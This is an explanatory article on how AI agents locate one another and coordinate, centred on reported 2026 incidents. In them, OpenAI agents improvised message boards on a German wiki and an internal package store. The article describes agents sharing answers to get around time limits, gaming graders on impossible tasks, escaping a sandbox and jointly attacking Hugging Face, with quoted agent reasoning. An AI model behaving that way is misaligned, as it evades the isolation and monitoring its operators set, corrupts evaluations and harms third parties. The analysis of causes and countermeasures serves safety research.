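# How AI agents find each other, and what a shared meeting place would change

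## What does it mean for AI agents to find each other?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and then waits for the next one, an agent asked to repair a faulty program will read the code, run it, look at the error, change something and try again. It may go on like this for days before it finishes or uses up its budget. Companies run many agents at once, and usually each works alone. In 2026, however, agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, found one another on a little-used German wiki and, separately, on a server inside the company. They used both places to trade answers and divide up work, although OpenAI had meant them to work independently.

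To find other agents, an agent has to learn or guess that they are running, and then reach a place where they will read what it writes.

### Agents and instances

A company can train a model once and then run as many copies of it as its computers can hold. Each running copy is an instance. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) defines an instance as a user together with a history of interaction, so two people's chat sessions with ChatGPT are separate instances. For an agent, the history consists of its task and whatever it has read and done since it started, which engineers call its context. Two instances of the same model have the same abilities and similar habits, but they don't share a context.

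Running thousands of instances makes economic sense because training a model is very expensive and copying it is cheap. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) notes that developers can spread the cost of training over millions of instances. Parallel work also saves time. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 instances of Claude, made by his employer Anthropic, to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. He writes that a single session "can only do one thing at a time", whereas one member of a team can fix bugs while another maintains the documentation. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks.

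Developers run the largest numbers of agents during training and testing, when they want a model to attempt many problems. In July 2026 OpenAI ran experiments on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. The company launched tens of thousands of agents for these experiments, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by three researchers from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. Because there were far more agents than tasks, some agents had exact duplicates working on the same problem elsewhere.

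An instance normally knows nothing of these others. Part of the reason is technical. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Developers can change this. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a product in which several agents share notes that last from one session to the next, with a log of which agent wrote what. But someone has to set up such a store, and they have a good reason not to do so for a test. If an agent copies its answer from another, its score is a poor measure of what it can do. In training, high scores shape the model's later behaviour, so training would also reward the copying.

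OpenAI therefore kept agents isolated in most of its training and testing, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). To enforce this isolation, OpenAI runs each agent's actions in a sandbox, a virtual computer that restricts what code the agent can run and what it can reach outside. As a separate safeguard, people or other models monitor the agent's actions, and often its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts), for signs of misconduct.

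### Three kinds of channel

A channel is anything that one agent can write to and another can read. The simplest kind is one that the designer assigns. Carlini's 16 agents each worked in a separate container, a sealed-off software environment, but all could copy from and add to one code repository. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file into a particular folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the repository's software forced the second to pick another. Carlini built no other means of communication, and the agents managed with this one, although their changes to the code often clashed. Designers can also give agents a shared forum, as researchers did for one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), where 45 agents had identical instructions to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects.

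Agents can communicate through public websites without anyone designing a channel for them. An agent with sufficient web access can leave messages on a wiki or in a public code repository, just as a person can. The German wiki, DSEWiki, was one such site, as were the public code repositories that instances of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 used to coordinate across separate test runs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported the Mythos 5 case in August 2026, and Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses it for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Some of the Mythos 5 instances also used accounts that other agents had created on the code-hosting site GitHub.

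The remaining kind is a by-product of shared infrastructure. When many sandboxes use the same service, whatever one agent leaves there may be visible to the rest. OpenAI's agents fetched software packages from an internal store that ran on Artifactory. On 12 May 2026, an agent left a note in the store asking whether anyone had found a missing file. Its chain of thought shows that it considered a reply unlikely. In July, other agents were looking for a way to cheat on tasks they could not solve when they noticed that the same store held traces of packages somebody else had fetched. According to Wijk and colleagues, this is how the agents learned that others were running in parallel. OpenAI had set up the store to deliver software, and nobody at the company had thought of it as a place to post messages.

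A channel is unsanctioned when agents use it to send messages and their operators did not intend that use. The same technology can be sanctioned or unsanctioned. Carlini's agents were instructed to communicate through code repositories, while the Mythos 5 instances did so without permission. A shared venue is a channel that lasts and that many agents can find and use. It is a monitored venue if operators permit its use and have people or other models check the contents.

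### Messages that outlast their writers

Durable records matter more to agents than they would to a group of people, because each instance stops when it finishes its task or uses up its budget. An operator may start some instances on Monday and others on Thursday, so the agent that wrote a message may have stopped before another agent reads it. They can still communicate through a file or a wiki page in that case, but not through a live connection.

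Carlini relied on this when he instructed his agents to maintain progress files so that their successors could continue the work, since his system kept starting new sessions in fresh containers "with no context". OpenAI's investigators found that unauthorised communication often began similarly. An agent would leave a note or file in an outside system, usually as a memory aid for itself. Other agents found it and realised that they could use the system to collaborate. A shared venue can therefore form even if no agent set out to contact another.

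It can also keep growing as the population changes. Wijk and colleagues report that in the July incident, more than 50 agents found the main board and began to take part within a few hours of its first message. Many more joined after OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and these newcomers could read what earlier agents had worked out.

### Focal points

An agent that suspects others exist but has no address for them faces a problem that economists studied long before there were language models. Schelling (1980), whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* first appeared in 1960, asked people to imagine that they had to meet someone in New York City without being told where, having a prior understanding with the other person, or being able to communicate. Each would know only that the other faced the same problem. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central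 Station. When he told them the date but not the hour, nearly all chose noon.

An answer to the puzzle is right only if the other person chooses it too. Going to one's favourite spot doesn't help, and neither does predicting where the other person would go on an ordinary day, because the other person is also trying to predict. Each has to pick the place that each expects the other to pick. Schelling called such an option a focal point, and others often call it a Schelling point. Tacit coordination means making matching choices in this way, without communicating.

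Schelling thought that a focal point needs to be both conspicuous and unique. A couple who lose each other in a department store can meet at the lost-and-found desk, but only if the store has just one. What people find conspicuous also depends, he wrote, on "time and place and who the people are". In an interview with Steelman (2005), *Thomas Schelling*, he said that many of the people he had asked in the 1950s where they would meet someone in New York were students at Yale. Most male students in New England attended men's colleges and most female students women's colleges, so couples would meet in New York, where their trains came in to Grand Central. When he asked students the same question decades later, they almost never answered Grand Central.

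A focal point thus works for a particular population, and copies of one model are unusually uniform. Anthropic's researchers observed that agents with the same model and similar contexts often act alike where people would make different choices. That should make it easier for the agents to settle on the same place without communicating, provided that something in their surroundings stands out.

### Cooperation and collusion

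Once agents share a venue, they can cooperate, which is often what their operators want. Collusion is cooperation against the wishes or interests of the operators or of third parties, as between competing sellers in a market. Hammond and colleagues distinguish this failure from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, and from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate.

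Anthropic's researchers put between three and eight agents in a simulated market, each selling at a profit and all with the same wholesale costs. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. The researchers then removed all direct communication, and the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny because they could all see a public board of listings. Both outcomes were bad for buyers, but in the second case there were no messages for a monitor to intercept.

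Others use "collusion" more loosely. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the report that revealed the German wiki, applies it to any joint effort that gave the agents an advantage on their task and that their developers had not meant to allow. By that standard, two agents that swap a useful link are colluding if the developer meant them to work separately, but not if the developer asked them to cooperate. For example, sharing a list of failed approaches was welcome in Carlini's repository but broke the rules of the test on OpenAI's package store. OpenAI similarly says that communication between agents is not a problem in itself. Anderson warns against treating collusion as the only danger, since training agents to resist one another can push them towards conflict.

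### The events of 2026

The main events fall within about eight months.

- **28 January.** Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum intended for posts by AI agents only. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, counted 47,241 agents and 361,605 posts there over 23 days.
- **11 May to 2 July: the wiki incident.** Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May and succeeded in writing to DSEWiki on 24 May. From 16 June they messaged one another openly. Apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July, they stopped on 22 June.
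- **8 to 13 July: the Hugging Face incident.** OpenAI had rebuilt its package store after an outage, which wiped out the messages there. Agents set up a new board on 8 July. Roughly 1,200 used it, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
- **16 and 21 July.** Hugging Face made the attack public, and five days later OpenAI disclosed its own involvement.
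- **26 August.** OpenAI published its full report, and Wijk and colleagues published theirs.
- **4 September.** The researchers behind collusion.wiki released about 18,000 posts from the wiki incident. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the news agency Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.
- **9 and 10 September.** Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who were still finding new ones.

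A swarm is a large group of agents that share information or divide up work without a fixed hierarchy imposed by people. The agents on the wiki and those that attacked Hugging Face were probably two separate swarms. The wiki agents had permission to read the web, whereas the attackers had first broken out of a sandbox meant to keep them off the web.

OpenAI has responded mainly by isolating its agents more strictly. It is building tighter sandboxes and restricting internet access, and it now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or testing. Anthropic researchers have suggested a central forum where agents could agree on common rules. They proposed it to keep agents that all behave alike from overloading a shared system, but operators could also monitor such a forum. Operators could therefore close the channels through which agents find each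 other, provide a monitored one, or try to do both. If they tried both, the result would depend largely on whether agents with a permitted venue would stop looking for others.

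## Why would an agent look for other agents?

An agent usually looks for other agents because it is stuck. In the incidents of 2026, most of the agents that sought out others had little chance of finishing their task alone, because the task had no solution or they had only seconds to answer. The search was also more rewarding because many copies were working on the same questions, each copy lost its notes when it stopped, and OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams.

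### Tasks that cannot be solved as set

The agent that left a note in OpenAI's package store on 12 May needed a protein database file it could not reach. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, it reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file. OpenAI has so many training tasks that it finds it hard to make sure every one can be solved as intended. Eric Wallace, an OpenAI researcher, told a security conference that in one case his team "accidentally forgot to upload the file" the agent needed, according to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026).

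ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the July incident, had the same defect on a larger scale. Each task names a flaw in a program that the agent must use to reach the hidden answer, or flag. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators estimate 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the named flaw. The agent that started the main July board had one of these programs, which discarded whatever the faulty code produced, so the flaw could not lead to the flag.

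Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. (The share of unsolved tasks is lower than the authors' estimate of impossible ones, perhaps because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag and so accepted flags obtained by other routes.) Difficulty may not explain the whole difference, since an agent with an easy task finishes early and has less time to come across a board. But OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, and that they were more likely to join in the longer they could work. Anderson likewise concludes that agents mainly sought out others after getting stuck.

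### Seconds to answer

The agents on the German wiki had answerable questions but very little time. Each agent received a series of questions, usually five. In an example that collusion.wiki reproduces, the agent believed it had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question. It then had a break of 43 and a half minutes, during which it did not know what the next question would be. Later questions allowed much less time, such as 65 seconds.

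An agent that learned the next question during the break could look up the answer before the clock started. Other agents further along in the same series already knew that question. *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a commentary by the IT company noze, quotes a post by an agent working on US workforce statistics. The agent listed the four states that had come up so far and asked anyone who was ahead to add the next. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, also attributes the collaboration to the time limits. Both rely on the agents' public posts because only OpenAI has the chains of thought, but a request for the next question leaves little doubt about its purpose.

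Agents in both groups had a poor chance of succeeding on their own. Time pressure doesn't explain the July incident, because many of the agents involved had budgets that lasted for days.

### Overlapping tasks and short lives

Another agent is worth finding only if it knows something useful. The wiki agents could help one another because they had the same series of questions and had reached different points in it. In July, some agents had exactly the same task. About ten hours after the main board opened, a second agent with the founder's impossible task arrived, and the founder sent over its notes because the newcomer had a much larger budget left.

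Agents' tasks could also overlap only in part. Agents with different ExploitGym programs expected the same kind of grader to score them, so a trick that fooled that grader would have helped them all. Wallace said agents with different tasks reasoned that helping the group could save everyone time.

Agents had a reason to write things down outside their own sandbox, even if they had no interest in company, because they didn't last long. According to noze, the wiki agents lasted less than an hour. In July, agents noticed that their containers sometimes reset, and some began to back up their notes on the board.

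### Training for teamwork

OpenAI trains its models to launch a few subagents for parts of a task and to exchange information with them through an official tool. When the company reviewed past training, it found rare cases where agents without this tool had improvised their own channel. OpenAI believes these agents were generalising from settings where collaboration helps. Training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

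OpenAI had trained the July agents' model while the earlier board existed, and its technical report suggests that this experience made the idea of a message board more obvious to them.

It is less certain that team training also made agents more obedient to one another. Anderson writes that OpenAI believes subagent training played "an important role" in causing agents to defer to other agents. However, OpenAI's post of 26 August attributes the unauthorised communication to multi-agent training, but treats agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals as a separate problem and does not trace it to subagent training. Wijk and colleagues mention a researcher's suggestion that training in collaboration could explain why agents followed requests on the board, but their investigation did not cover this question.

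Instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission, so a comparison with Anthropic could help. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way. He would find it more worrying if agents had learned to seek each other out as a general strategy for getting high scores, because that strategy could emerge without team training.

### When reading pays

An invented example shows how these causes combine. Suppose an agent answers a question correctly 40% of the time alone, and 90% of the time if it finds an answer that another agent has posted. Let q be the chance that such an answer is on the board. An agent that looks then succeeds with probability 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.5q. Looking therefore raises its chance of success by 0.5q, before accounting for the time it takes. If that time lowers the chance by 0.05, looking helps only when q is above 0.1.

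The probability q that an earlier agent has posted an answer depends on how many agents have had the same question. Suppose each had a 40% chance of solving it, and one solver in ten posted the answer. Each agent then had a 4% chance of posting an answer, so after n agents q = 1 − 0.96ⁿ.

| Earlier agents with the same question | q | Gain from reading, after the cost of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
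| 3 | 0.12 | +0.01 |
| 10 | 0.34 | +0.12 |
| 50 | 0.87 | +0.39 |

The first few agents lose by looking for others, but a board can still get started if some agents have tasks they can't do alone. Such an agent gives up nothing by spending time on a search, so even a tiny q justifies it. The agent that left the note on 12 May thought a reply unlikely, but it had no better use for its time.

The formula also assumes that earlier agents succeed or fail independently, but copies of one model often fail on the same questions. On hard questions, q would therefore grow more slowly than the table shows, and if the task is impossible, no number of copies will produce an honest answer. Copies are most useful to each other when their situations differ, such as when one has a file that another lacks or is two questions ahead.

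### Why would an agent post?

Reading posted answers can help an agent, but posting one helps only others, because the agent that posts already has the answer and spends time sharing it. If every agent acted only to raise its own score, none would post answers, q would stay at zero, and there would be nothing to read.

Requests for help are easy to explain, but they were a minority on the July board. Wijk and colleagues counted 19,261 questions and requests, 37,386 messages that shared information or ideas, and 6,716 that reported results. The last two groups, which offered something, made up about 70% of these messages.

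Some of this was trade, as when OpenAI observed agents offering their expertise in exchange for help elsewhere. An agent that runs for days may well get that help. But an agent that is about to stop can't be helping others for that reason. One wiki agent, quoted by noze, worked out that its session would probably end with the fifth answer. It urged others to post their result first and only then answer, within 13 seconds. An agent that followed this advice used part of that short time to help agents that could never help it in return.

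One possible explanation is habit. Language models learn from human text, which includes many forum threads where people answer strangers' questions. noze argues that cooperation is a common pattern in such text and that time pressure made it the most rewarding move. The agents thanked one another, wished each other luck and apologised for false alarms, which fits this account. However, human text also describes plenty of people who take advice and give none, so habit alone doesn't predict that agents would share. The idea is also hard to check against transcripts, because an agent acting out of habit might not give that as its reason.

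The transcripts offer more support for a learned disposition to help peers. One agent in July noted that its task would end if it succeeded and that "board helps others but we don't need", but decided to contribute anyway. Another thought it might be unfair to withhold a vulnerability from agents with their own deadlines, although it knew its task did not tell it to help them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own task, and didn't seem to free-ride on others' work.

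Training could lead agents to look for other agents even if it grades each one separately. Reinforcement learning usually strengthens everything an agent did during a successful attempt. If agents that read a board also tend to post on it, and reading raises their scores, training may strengthen posting too. This is a conjecture, but it fits OpenAI's finding that training reinforced the use of improvised channels.

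A more philosophical explanation relies on the agents being copies. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, argued in the 1980s that identical reasoners in identical positions should expect to reach the same decision, so each should choose as if it were choosing for all. He called this superrationality. In the example above, each copy succeeds 40% of the time if they all stay silent. If every copy that solves the question posts the answer, q reaches 0.99 after ten copies, and later copies succeed about 85% of the time, even after accounting for the search. A copy that expects the others to decide as it does should therefore post.

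The argument is less straightforward when the copies act one after another. An agent that has already read the board knows what earlier copies did, and its own post cannot change that. To justify posting, it has to ask which rule it would want every copy to follow, even though following the rule no longer benefits it. Wijk and colleagues quote no agent reasoning this way in their discussion of motives. The closest example is an agent that agreed to risk its own task for the group, citing fairness and the expected total benefit. It considered what others would gain, but did not argue that other copies would choose as it did.

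An agent may help an exact duplicate simply to get its own task solved. The founder of the July board reasoned that its duplicate had the budget to take over the research. If an agent doesn't mind which instance solves the task, handing over its notes serves its aim. This can't explain why agents help agents that have different tasks. The learned disposition is the best-supported explanation for that.

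Even that support is limited, because models don't always write down what drives their choices. Wijk and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to find and summarise many of the excerpts. They warn that its selection may make the agents' reasoning look more charitable than it was.

### Company or advantage?

The agents' excited reactions are poor evidence of loneliness, because agents reacted the same way to technical progress. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" in its chain of thought, which reads like relief at no longer being alone. When an attack on Hugging Face succeeded, one agent responded, "BOOM! It works". The exclamations show that an agent had found something it could use.

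Agents with solvable tasks looked for contact less often than agents without them, which suggests that agents did not value contact for its own sake. The founder of the July board also waited about seven hours between discovering that it could write to the package store and sending its first message to anyone. By then it had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed that other agents were using the store. Other agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left.

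The agents' stated motives support the same conclusion. Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 of them as interested in the grader, and 21 as wanting to help peers, strengthen the group or return favours. The gap is large, though an agent could have several motives and the investigators did not check the labels in detail.

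The simpler account is that agents sought contact because it raised their chance of success. This explains the search well if success means what the agents believed would count. By July 9 they had worked out how to produce flags that OpenAI's grader would have accepted. They carried on because they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly expected a check on how they had obtained each flag.

It explains less of what agents did once they had found each other. Some helped others when they had nothing to gain, and one observed that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work, away from its original task. A disposition to help peers can explain this without any desire for company. The agents' persistence doesn't establish such a desire either. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the researchers behind the wiki report, told Fortune that the agents had tried "a variety of venues", but an agent that is still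 stuck when one venue fails has the same reason to try another.

If agents look for others because they are stuck, giving them an acceptable way to stop should make such searches rarer. OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. That could stop the agents with the least to lose from searching, and they are the most likely to start a board. It would have less effect on an agent with 65 seconds to answer a solvable question, because reading the board becomes worthwhile for that agent as soon as a few others have posted.

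## How can agents that cannot talk choose the same place?

An agent that wants help from other agents but has no address for them must guess where they will look. Language models are good at this kind of guess, mainly because they tend to favour the same options even when they aren't trying to match. Even a weak tendency can bring many agents together. If one in ten would choose a particular site, about a hundred out of a thousand would go there.

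### Too many right answers

Suppose two players each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they choose the same one. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 100 win. Each of these is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player can improve on by changing only their own. If both have chosen 37, either would lose the prize by moving to 50. Standard game theory therefore rules out mismatches but gives no reason to prefer one match to another. Both players choosing at random is also an equilibrium, because if one does so, every number gives the other the same 1% chance of winning.

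Agents looking for each other on the web face the same problem, except that they choose among sites instead of numbers. Each agent needs to favour one site for a reason that the others will also have. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses a salience function S(e) to score how much each equilibrium e stands out to a player. The focal point is the equilibrium with the highest score. If both players have the same function and a single option scores highest, they choose the same one. If one player's function strongly favours the first option and the other's strongly favours the second, no focal point exists.

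Ties are a problem too. If two agents must choose among nine wikis that look alike and one forum, both should choose the forum, even if they would rather use a wiki, because they have no way to single out the same wiki. Drawing on earlier research, Aharon and colleagues list four ways an option can stand out: it can be the only one with some property, the only one without it, the centre of the set, or its largest or smallest member. These can point to different options. For example, people choosing a number from 1 to 100 often pick 1, 50 or 100.

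Economists still disagree about how people match each other's choices. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2008), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested two explanations. In cognitive hierarchy theory, players start from what others would choose without much thought and respond to that. In team reasoning, players look for the way of choosing that would work best for the pair if both used it. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, tested team reasoning against a simpler account, in which each player responds to a partner who chooses at random. Their results did not fit the simpler account.

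Copies of one model could choose the same place by either route, but the first should be unusually easy for them. A copy can take its own first inclination as a fair guide to another copy's, whereas a person has to imagine what a stranger would choose without thinking.

### A measure of agreement

Researchers measure tacit coordination with the coordination index (CI), the probability that two randomly drawn players chose the same option. If n players take part and m_j of them choose option j, then

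CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / n(n − 1)

where the sum runs over all the options. Take ten players who split 6, 2, 1 and 1 over four options. The group of six contributes 6 × 5 = 30, the group of two contributes 2, and the players on their own contribute nothing. The denominator is 10 × 9 = 90, so the index is 32/90, or 0.36.

An index of 0.36 would be poor with two options but impressive with fifty, so the normalised index multiplies the CI by the number of options, which gives 1.42 here. Random choice gives about 1 however many options there are, and perfect agreement gives the number of options, in this case 4.

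The largest group, the six players who agreed, accounts for 30 of the 32. A population can therefore score well above chance even if many of its members choose something else.

### Models against people

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the 28 multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options. The questions came with three instructions. Under "pick", a player chose an option and earned its points. Under "guess", the player guessed what a partner had chosen. Under "coordinate", both players earned points only if they matched. The prompts told the models that their partner was another language model.

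The average normalised scores below are for people and large models from two families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Each family's score pools its models' answers.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
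| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agreed little more often than chance when they just picked, and much more often when they tried to match. Their agreement score rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. The models' score rose by between 0.15 and 0.29 with the same change of instruction. Most of the models' agreement was present before they were told to match, which suggests that it came more from shared leanings than from reasoning about a partner.

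The models' advantage shrank when the researchers pooled seven models from three families, adding OpenAI's open GPT-oss models to Llama and Qwen. This mixed group still beat people at picking and stayed competitive in Amsterdam, but people clearly did better in Nottingham when they had to guess or coordinate. Models from a single family agreed substantially more because their answers varied less. Aharon and colleagues write that people kept their lead in Nottingham even against a single family, but the averages for Llama and Qwen don't show this, so the remark may apply mainly to GPT-oss.

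The models coordinated less well than people on questions where people share a strong expectation. People trying to match each other overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from five times of the week, while the models split between two answers. Given four US states and Ontario, people chose Florida, but the models tended to take whichever option came first. Most people chose "win money" from a list of prizes, but the models more often chose "win chocolate". On that question, the models agreed slightly less when told to coordinate (2.71) than when told to pick (2.80).

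The experiment varied the order of the options, which lowered the scores of models that habitually take the first one. Suppose a model always takes the first of five options, and each of the three orders starts with a different one. Its 90 answers then split evenly over three options, for a normalised score of 1.63. If every run used the same order, it would score a perfect 5. Agents that get the same list of results from the same search are closer to the second case, so the experiment may understate how often they would end up on the same page.

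Aharon and colleagues ran the two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and found that more reasoning brought no clear improvement and sometimes a decline. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then took the first option anyway. When the options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, of which 2000 stands out, it often chose 1978 if the prompt mentioned Nottingham, because the local football club won the league that year. Other models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the set. Both are good reasons, but a reason only helps if the partner arrives at the same one, and longer reasoning gives a model more chances to arrive at a different one.

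Models coordinated better with a shared cue. When prompted to choose as a person from Nottingham would, they nearly always picked Saturday night, and their score for that question reached 4.74 out of 5. The same cue did not help on the Florida question. With a different prompt, which included a recommendation to pick the option most unlike the others, they almost always chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. They then matched each other about as well as people did when coordinating, but they settled on a different place.

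When Aharon and colleagues mixed answers from people and the larger GPT-oss model under the "coordinate" instruction, the score was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. An operator who tries to predict where agents will gather by checking only the places that seem obvious to people could easily miss the one that seems obvious to the agents.

Models from different companies agree less often than closely related models do, but they still agree often. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal test of five models from five developers. Each model received 75 short prompts, such as "An island", and earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. The best performer, GPT-5, matched 1.84 of the other four on average. On average, any two models matched about 43% of the time, although they had no list of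 answers to choose from. All five answered 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and four named Springfield as a minor American town.

A commenter objected that this was shared bias, since the models might be repeating common patterns without thinking about each other. In reply, the author quoted reasoning in which Claude looked for a "schelling point answer". Both could be right, because a model can try to predict the others' answers and still succeed mainly because they all started with the same idea. The post had no condition in which models answered without trying to match. Aharon and colleagues' experiment had one for other models, and its "pick" scores support the commenter's explanation.

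Most of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Aharon and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but based their main analysis on open models whose full reasoning they could read.

### Agreement that nobody asked for

Anthropic has seen copies of its models make identical choices in much less constrained settings. In an early version of an experiment in which agents built a game together, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time. Each could choose almost any name for its branch, a separate line of work in the code repository, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". Even if the other 12 names were all different, two agents picked at random had a 35% chance of having chosen the same name.

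Other experiments had similar results. In a writing workshop where agents received no guidance about subject matter, several agents across several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to build something impressive of its own, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself.

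These agents were not trying to match, and some would have done better by choosing differently. They made the same choice because little distinguished them. Anthropic expects more variety in real-world use, where agents have different histories and don't all run on Claude. This limits what we can infer from the branch names about agents on the open web. The limit matters less for a batch of training runs, where a company may start many copies of a model with nearly the same instructions.

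Researchers still dispute whether models are this alike in general. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 25 models that each gave 50 answers to open-ended questions, and reported shared ideas and even identical phrases across different models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) replies that two answers to the same question will look similar whatever their content. When two answers to the same question contained different ideas, 20 to 32% of such pairs still passed the earlier paper's threshold for convergence. The earlier paper's own pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the objection explains much of the reported similarity but perhaps not all of it. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more varied.

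Agents need more than similar text to meet, because two agents can describe the same kind of website in similar words and still go to different addresses. The branch names are stronger evidence because they matched exactly.

### When copies need to differ

Agents need to make the same choice to meet, but different choices to divide up work. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities with 13 models and about 53,000 single-round games. The players could not communicate and knew only that the others ran the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible joint result to 1 for the best. A score of 0 matched the result of the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, which in a simple matching game is equivalent to choosing at random.

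In one example, two players want to match but prefer different options. If both choose A, one earns 3 points and the other earns 2. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each earns only 1.2 on average. Two copies that tend to choose the same option can therefore easily beat that average.

In two-player games, the strongest models came close to the best joint result. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached it in five of seven types of game, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four. The eleven smaller open models were inconsistent. Many did well when the players' interests coincided, but several scored below −0.5 in games that rewarded players for choosing different options, because the two copies of the same model reasoned alike and took the same role. Within this group, bigger models did not consistently do better.

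GPT-5.6 Luna must have done well in this type of game, since its weaker scores all came in other types. This is puzzling because identical copies with nothing to tell them apart can't reliably choose different options. Whatever inclines one towards an option inclines the other too, and choosing at random only brings them to the baseline. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player index to break the tie. But the experiment ran them as Player 1 and Player 2, and if the prompts revealed this, Player 1 could take the first option and Player 2 the second.

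Aharon and colleagues' bargaining game shows how a difference in position can help players coordinate. Two players occupy different squares on a board and, without communicating, each assign several discs to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value; otherwise, both lose a fifth of it. An obvious rule is to give each disc to the nearer player, which produces different shares even though both players reason the same way. A model paired with a person earned about 61 points in total over the games, compared with 51 for two people. A fixed rule that always gave discs to the nearer player earned 66 to 76.

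Knowing that they were playing copies of themselves may have affected the models' choices less than Sinishaw and colleagues suggest. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, most open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. Superrational players would cooperate for the reason Hofstadter gave, but a model that had simply learned to be cooperative would cooperate too. The experiment didn't test models that believed they were facing a different model, so it can't show which explanation is right.

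Larger groups did worse. Sinishaw and colleagues put four to six agents into two teams, leaving out the two strongest models because of the cost. With three options, most models scored below the baseline in nearly every type of game. However, these games rewarded teams for how they distributed their members, and even the one called coordination required two teams to adopt similar distributions. That is harder than going to one place, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a larger group could find a meeting point.

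The similarity that helps agents arrive at the same place becomes a handicap when they have to take turns. Anthropic saw this when it asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they all checked the system constantly, up to 30 times a second, to get their own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

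### Why a small bias is enough

A 10% chance that any given player comes to your favourite place can be enough in a large population, even though it is close to failure in a two-player game.

Suppose 1,000 agents each choose one of 10,000 sites at random. There are 499,500 possible pairs of agents, and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the same site, so about 50 pairs meet, scattered across many sites. About 95 agents share a site with at least one other agent, nearly all of them in groups of two.

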